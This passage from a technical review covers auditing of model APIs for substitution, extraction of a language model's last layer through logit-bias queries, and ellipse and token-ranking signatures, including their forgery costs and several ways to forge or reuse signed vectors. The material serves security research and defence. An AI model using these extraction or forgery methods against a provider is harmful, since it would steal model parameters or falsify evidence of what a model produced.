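A distilled student differs from its teacher far more than a lightly fine-tuned model differs from its parent, so a test that compares the student's answers with the teacher's should distinguish them with enough samples. The test needs many answers from both models, so it is unsuitable for a single disputed essay.

A failed test also doesn't prove that someone swapped the model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. Some may have compressed the weights or used different sampling settings. A company can also fail by adding a green-list watermark to an otherwise unchanged model, because the test detects the watermark. The US agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, so a test run from a suspected account would examine those altered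 answers instead of the model's normal output.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for honest differences. It looks for a dishonest company that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights and computes, for each answer,

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of that surprisal under the model's predicted probabilities. If a 100-token answer has an expected surprisal of 100, a standard deviation of 12 and an actual surprisal of 140, z is 3.3. The auditor first adjusts the temperature so that the average z across all the answers is near zero, which corrects for most differences in settings, and then counts the answers with z above 3.

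With 200 requests, this method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including a version of Gao and colleagues' test, never detected the substitution after the auditor had set their thresholds to tolerate the same honest differences. *API-TAIL* can still miss a substitute that is closely related to the advertised model. In one setting where Qwen3.6-27B was substituted for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, it never detected the substitution at a rate of 10%, and did so only 7% of the time at 25%.

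*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) aims to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest company cannot single them out.

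### Recovering the weights of small networks

For some small networks, an outsider can recover the weights. The attacks exploit ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for a weighted sum u of their inputs. A unit that computes max(0, 2x − 6) outputs 0 until x reaches 3 and then rises with a slope of 2. An attacker who varies the input in small steps can find the bend at 3 and measure how much the slope changes. But max(0, 6 − 2x) bends at the same place by the same amount, so the attacker can't tell from the bend whether the weight is 2 or −2. With 50 units, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10¹⁵.

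According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), an attack from 2020 could find a network's weights, apart from their signs, with a manageable number of queries, but needed exponential time to find the signs. Later attacks found the signs in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Researchers then extended the approach to networks that return only a label, such as "dog" or "car". *Normal Alignment* (2026) recovers all the signs exactly in polynomial time even for these networks.

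These attacks do not transfer to a chatbot. Carlini and colleagues point out that a language model takes tokens as inputs, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount to look for a bend. Language models also use smoother units than ReLU, contain attention and normalisation layers that the attacks cannot handle, and are orders of magnitude larger. Their APIs return numbers with limited precision. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output end of the network instead of the input end.

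### The last layer of a production model

A language model's last step computes the logits by multiplying the hidden state, a list of d numbers, by a matrix W that has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. The model's width, d, is much smaller than v. Llama 3 8B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its logit vectors therefore have 128,256 entries each but all lie in the same 4,096-dimensional subspace, just as all the points on a tabletop lie in one plane of a three-dimensional room.

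Anyone who can collect logit vectors can measure this slice. Singular value decomposition finds how far the vectors spread in each independent direction. As the collection grows, the number of directions with substantial spread rises to d and then stops. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, it stops at about 2,048, the model's true width. The same calculation recovers W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix. The outputs cannot fully determine W, because moving such a matrix from W into the earlier layers does not change any logit.

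OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to chosen logits. A large enough bias moves any token into the returned list, where its log-probability can be compared with that of an unbiased reference token. If a token with a bias of 20 has a log-probability of −0.1 and the reference token has −2.4, the first token's logit without the bias is 17.7 lower than the reference token's (2.3 − 20 = −17.7). Repeating this for the other tokens fills in the full logit vector.

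Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the whole last matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, apart from that ambiguity, for less than $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200 and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment and helped confirm the result.

The recovered matrix is only a small part of a model and cannot generate text on its own. In Llama 3 8B, it would contain 525 million of the 8 billion weights, or about 7%. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to make the attack harder. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) reports that by ICLR 2026, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds.

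The flat slice identifies a model because another model's logits almost never lie in it. The slice is called a linear signature, and it is easy to forge. About d logit vectors from the model are enough to determine the slice, and a forger can then shift any other model's output into it.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Finlayson and colleagues use a second constraint that is much harder to copy. Before the last matrix, nearly all current language models normalise the hidden state, which means that they rescale it to a fixed length. Leaving out constants, the normalised state is

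x̂ = x / √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

This always has length 1, so it lies on a sphere. The model then stretches it by a fixed list of numbers γ, shifts it by another list β, and multiplies by W:

logits = W · (γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Stretching, rotating and shifting a sphere turns it into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. Every logit vector that the model produces lies on the surface of this ellipsoid, whatever the prompt.

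Take a toy model with a width of 2 and four tokens. Its normalised state is (a, b) with a² + b² = 1, and its last layer turns this into the logits 3a, b, −2a and −a − b. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the logits are

1.8, 0.8, −1.2, −1.4

The third logit is always −2/3 times the first, which is this model's linear signature. The ellipse is the additional rule

(z₁ / 3)² + z₂² = 1

Here the ellipse rule gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Someone who has recovered only the linear signature might submit 1.8, 1.0, −1.2 and −1.6. The third number is still −2/3 of the first, but the ellipse rule gives 1.36 instead of 1.

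An API that returns log-probabilities reveals the same information. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every logit, so the toy model's log-probabilities are −0.377, −1.377, −3.377 and −3.577. Their average is −2.177, and subtracting it recovers the original four logits. The verifier can make this work for any model by shifting its logits so that they average zero.

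The verifier checks a vector by undoing the last layer and measuring the length of what remains. For a genuine vector, that length is 1, up to rounding. The verifier needs W, γ and β but not the prompt or the rest of the weights. Each token position provides a vector of precise numbers, so one position is enough, whereas a watermark may need hundreds.

### The test on open models

Finlayson and colleagues generated log-probabilities with Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b and the second-to-last checkpoint from Olmo 2's training. They then gave each model's vectors the linear signature of every other model, so that only the ellipse could distinguish them. In every case, the vectors fit the ellipse of the model that had produced them most closely, by several orders of magnitude. This held even for the two versions of Olmo 2, which differ only by the final part of one training run.

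The test covers few models, but the gap is so large that more samples would hardly change the result. Classifiers of natural traces do far worse on closely related models, such as the four sizes of Qwen2.5.

The geometry implies an exception when a developer fine-tunes only the layers before the final normalisation. The ellipse depends only on that normalisation and the last matrix, so the old and new models have the same ellipse. A match therefore identifies a last layer, which several models may share.

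Changes to the output can also interfere with verification. A different temperature multiplies all the logits by a constant, which puts them on a larger or smaller ellipsoid. A verifier can still recognise the rescaled ellipsoid if the temperature stays the same. If the API returns fewer than d log-probabilities, the verifier can rule a model out when the visible numbers fall outside the ellipsoid's projection, but can't confirm a match. Anyone can remove the signature by changing the numbers slightly.

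### What a forgery costs

Finlayson and colleagues define forgery as producing a new vector that passes the check without access to the model's weights. The only general method they know is to collect genuine vectors, fit an ellipsoid to them, and pick new points on it.

Five points determine an ellipse in a plane. The equation of an ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, so the forger needs about that many vectors. For a model of width 64 this is 2,144, and for one of width 8,192 it is almost 34 million. An API that reveals only a few log-probabilities at a time requires about d queries per vector, and the prompts have to get longer as the forger runs out of short ones. The number of queries therefore grows roughly as d³ log d.

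| Model | Width | Vectors needed | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Hypothetical 70B model at gpt-4-turbo's price | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

These costs use OpenAI's prices from September 2025, and the last figure is high largely because of the assumed price. Increasing the width from 4,650 to 8,192 multiplies d³ by about 5.5, but the cost rises by a factor of 109. At gpt-3.5-turbo's price, the queries for the 70B model would cost about $820,000, which a large company could easily afford.

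The computation is a bigger obstacle. Fitting the ellipsoid means solving about d² equations with about d² unknowns, and ordinary methods for n equations take on the order of n³ steps, which makes d⁶ here. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a real trained model with a width of 64 and one million parameters. From there to a width of 8,192 is a factor of 128, so the fitting time grows by

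128⁶ ≈ 4.4 × 10¹²

They timed the fitting on 64 processors for widths from 8 to 256 and extrapolated to larger widths. The estimated time was 254 years at a width of 4,096 and 16,167 years at 8,192, though they caution that these numbers are meant only to give an intuition. The best method they cite also needs memory proportional to d⁴, where d is the width. At a width of 8,192, an array of d⁴ four-byte numbers would take up about 18 petabytes.

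The estimate for babbage-002 is four years, which seems to be based on a width of 2,048. At 1,536, the width in the paper's cost table, the same curve gives about eight and a half months. A determined forger with enough memory might well succeed, since the queries would cost $1,056 and the computation would take less than a year on 64 processors. The protection is therefore strong for large models but doubtful for the smallest commercial ones.

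Recovery was also imperfect at a width of 64. Real normalisation layers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which puts the vectors slightly inside the ellipsoid and distorts the fit. Collecting more vectors helped up to a point. A forger would need a fit accurate enough that new vectors fall within the verifier's tolerance, which is harder than recovering roughly the right shape.

### How far the claim holds

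Nobody has proved that forging an ellipse signature is hard. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) wrote in the preprint that producing vectors with the signature was "practically infeasible" without the model's weights. In the conference version, they added "using currently known methods" and wrote that they cannot mathematically rule out a way to forge vectors without fitting the ellipsoid.

A better algorithm could greatly shorten the attack. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices lowers the exponent from 6 to about 5.6 for simpler fitting methods, which would reduce 16,167 years to roughly 2,500 if nothing else changed. With an exponent of 4, the lowest that faster matrix methods could reach, the time would be about one year. The attacker's work grows only as a power of the width, whereas cryptographers usually want it to grow exponentially, so that a slightly longer key is enough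 to offset faster computers.

Finlayson and colleagues also argue that a forger needs on the order of d² vectors in the worst case, whatever the algorithm, because many different ellipsoids fit a smaller set of points. This assumes that the forger knows nothing else about the ellipsoid. If the model has no shift β, the ellipsoid is symmetric around zero, so reversing every sign in a genuine centred vector gives another point on it. In the toy example, the reversed vector (−1.8, −0.8, 1.2, 1.4) passes the check. Reversing the signs makes the least likely token the most likely, so it is useless for faking an answer, but it shows that the formal definition of forgery is easier to meet than it sounds.

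A public service that reported how far a submitted vector is from the ellipsoid could make useful forgeries easy. Along any straight line, the squared length that the service measures is a quadratic function of position, so an attacker could find where the line crosses the surface from three exact measurements. As with public watermark detectors, the safest service would return only a yes or no, and only to a few trusted people.

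This difficulty disappears once the weights are public. Anyone can compute an open model's ellipse directly and place any number of vectors on it, and the same would be true of a closed model if its weights leaked. A match then shows only that whoever made the vector had the last layer's weights.

### The ellipse as a secret key

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipse like the key in a message authentication code. In such a code, two people share a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the recipient computes it again to check that the message is genuine. With a language model, the log-probabilities serve as both the message and the tag:

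1. The provider gives the ellipse to a trusted third party.
2. The model answers a user, and the API returns the log-probabilities at every token.
3. The user keeps the text and the vectors.
4. In a dispute, the third party checks whether the vectors lie on the ellipse.

The paper's example is a user who sues over a harmful answer that the provider denies generating. If the law required providers to deposit their ellipses, the third party could settle the question without seeing the prompt or the full model.

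The third party would have to be very trustworthy, because whoever can check the signature can also forge it. Anyone who knows the last layer can make a valid vector by choosing a point on the sphere and applying the layer. Digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem, but the proofs greatly increase the computation needed for each answer.

The scheme also authenticates each vector separately, so a forger can reuse genuine ones. To make the model appear to have written a certain sentence, the forger could collect, for each token in the sentence, a genuine vector that gives that token the highest probability. Placed in order, the vectors would each pass authentication. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at most 100,000 vectors would be enough to forge any text.

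One of the two defences Finlayson and colleagues offer against this is to give the verifier a database of everything the provider's models have ever produced, though they acknowledge that this might cost too much. With such a database, the verifier could look up the disputed answer directly and would have less need for the signature.

Their other defence relies on log-probabilities containing a lot of information about the preceding text. Researchers have trained inverters, models that reconstruct this text from the log-probability vectors. If an inverter takes the vectors from the second half of an answer and reconstructs a different first half, somebody has probably spliced the answer together. The check is promising, but it replaces a precise geometric test with a statistical judgement, and a forger could search for vectors that lead the inverter to reconstruct the expected text.

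A forger can avoid splicing by asking the model to repeat a paragraph, which also works against an exact re-run. An inverter might recover the instruction to repeat from the vectors, but a checker can't detect that instruction from the signature alone.

The signature also does not show which token the software drew. A vector that gives "safe" a probability of 60% and "toxic" 1% has a valid signature whichever of the two words appears in the text. The verifier would have to calculate how probable the whole text is under its vectors, and treat a series of very unlikely words as a sign of tampering.

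Finlayson and colleagues concede that a proper authentication code would be more secure, but argue that the ellipse already exists without any change to the model. That helps an investigator who has obtained log-probabilities and the last layer. The proposed legal scheme, however, requires the provider to deposit its ellipse and return log-probabilities to users, and a provider willing to do both could instead sign the text, using much less data. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, one full vector takes about half a megabyte at four bytes per number, so a 200-token answer would require about 100 megabytes of log-probabilities.

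### Signatures from token rankings

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a signature that needs only the order of the tokens from most to least likely, not their probabilities. Because the logits lie in a flat slice, most orders cannot occur. For example, with seven tokens and a width of three, one random matrix could produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders, or 7%. For real vocabularies, the share is so small that another model almost certainly cannot produce the same full ranking.

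This signature is so sensitive that after a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the small model Pythia 70M could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings tested. Larger models take some effort to check. Telling Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version took about 30 minutes for one ranking and required the order of the top 2,481 tokens.

Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. This result is stronger than anything known for the ellipse, but it concerns the task of building a new last layer with the same possible rankings, whereas the forger in the ellipse paper needs a single vector that passes. According to the later paper, forging single outputs remains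 an open question for both signatures. The proof also concerns only the hardest cases, and the matrices of actual language models might be easier to find.

In a small experiment, fitting a 128 × 64 matrix to more than 50 rankings generally failed. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the fitted matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original. These results support the claim for one common fitting method.

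If a provider publishes full rankings, an outsider who collects enough of them can approximate the model's last layer. The approximation is too coarse to forge the signature, but it would still reveal the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggest returning only the top d tokens, which were enough to distinguish all but nearly identical models in their tests but too few to approximate the layer well. Someone who finds supposedly leaked weights online could then check whether the weights can produce the rankings that the official API returns.

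Both signatures depend on an API that returns information about token probabilities as well as text. If the API returns only text, an outsider could try to estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly, but measuring the log-probability of a one-in-a-million token to within 0.001 would take about 10¹² samples. An essay or email contains only the sampled tokens, so a verifier cannot check it against an ellipse or a ranking, and a forger who only needs convincing text does not need to copy either signature.
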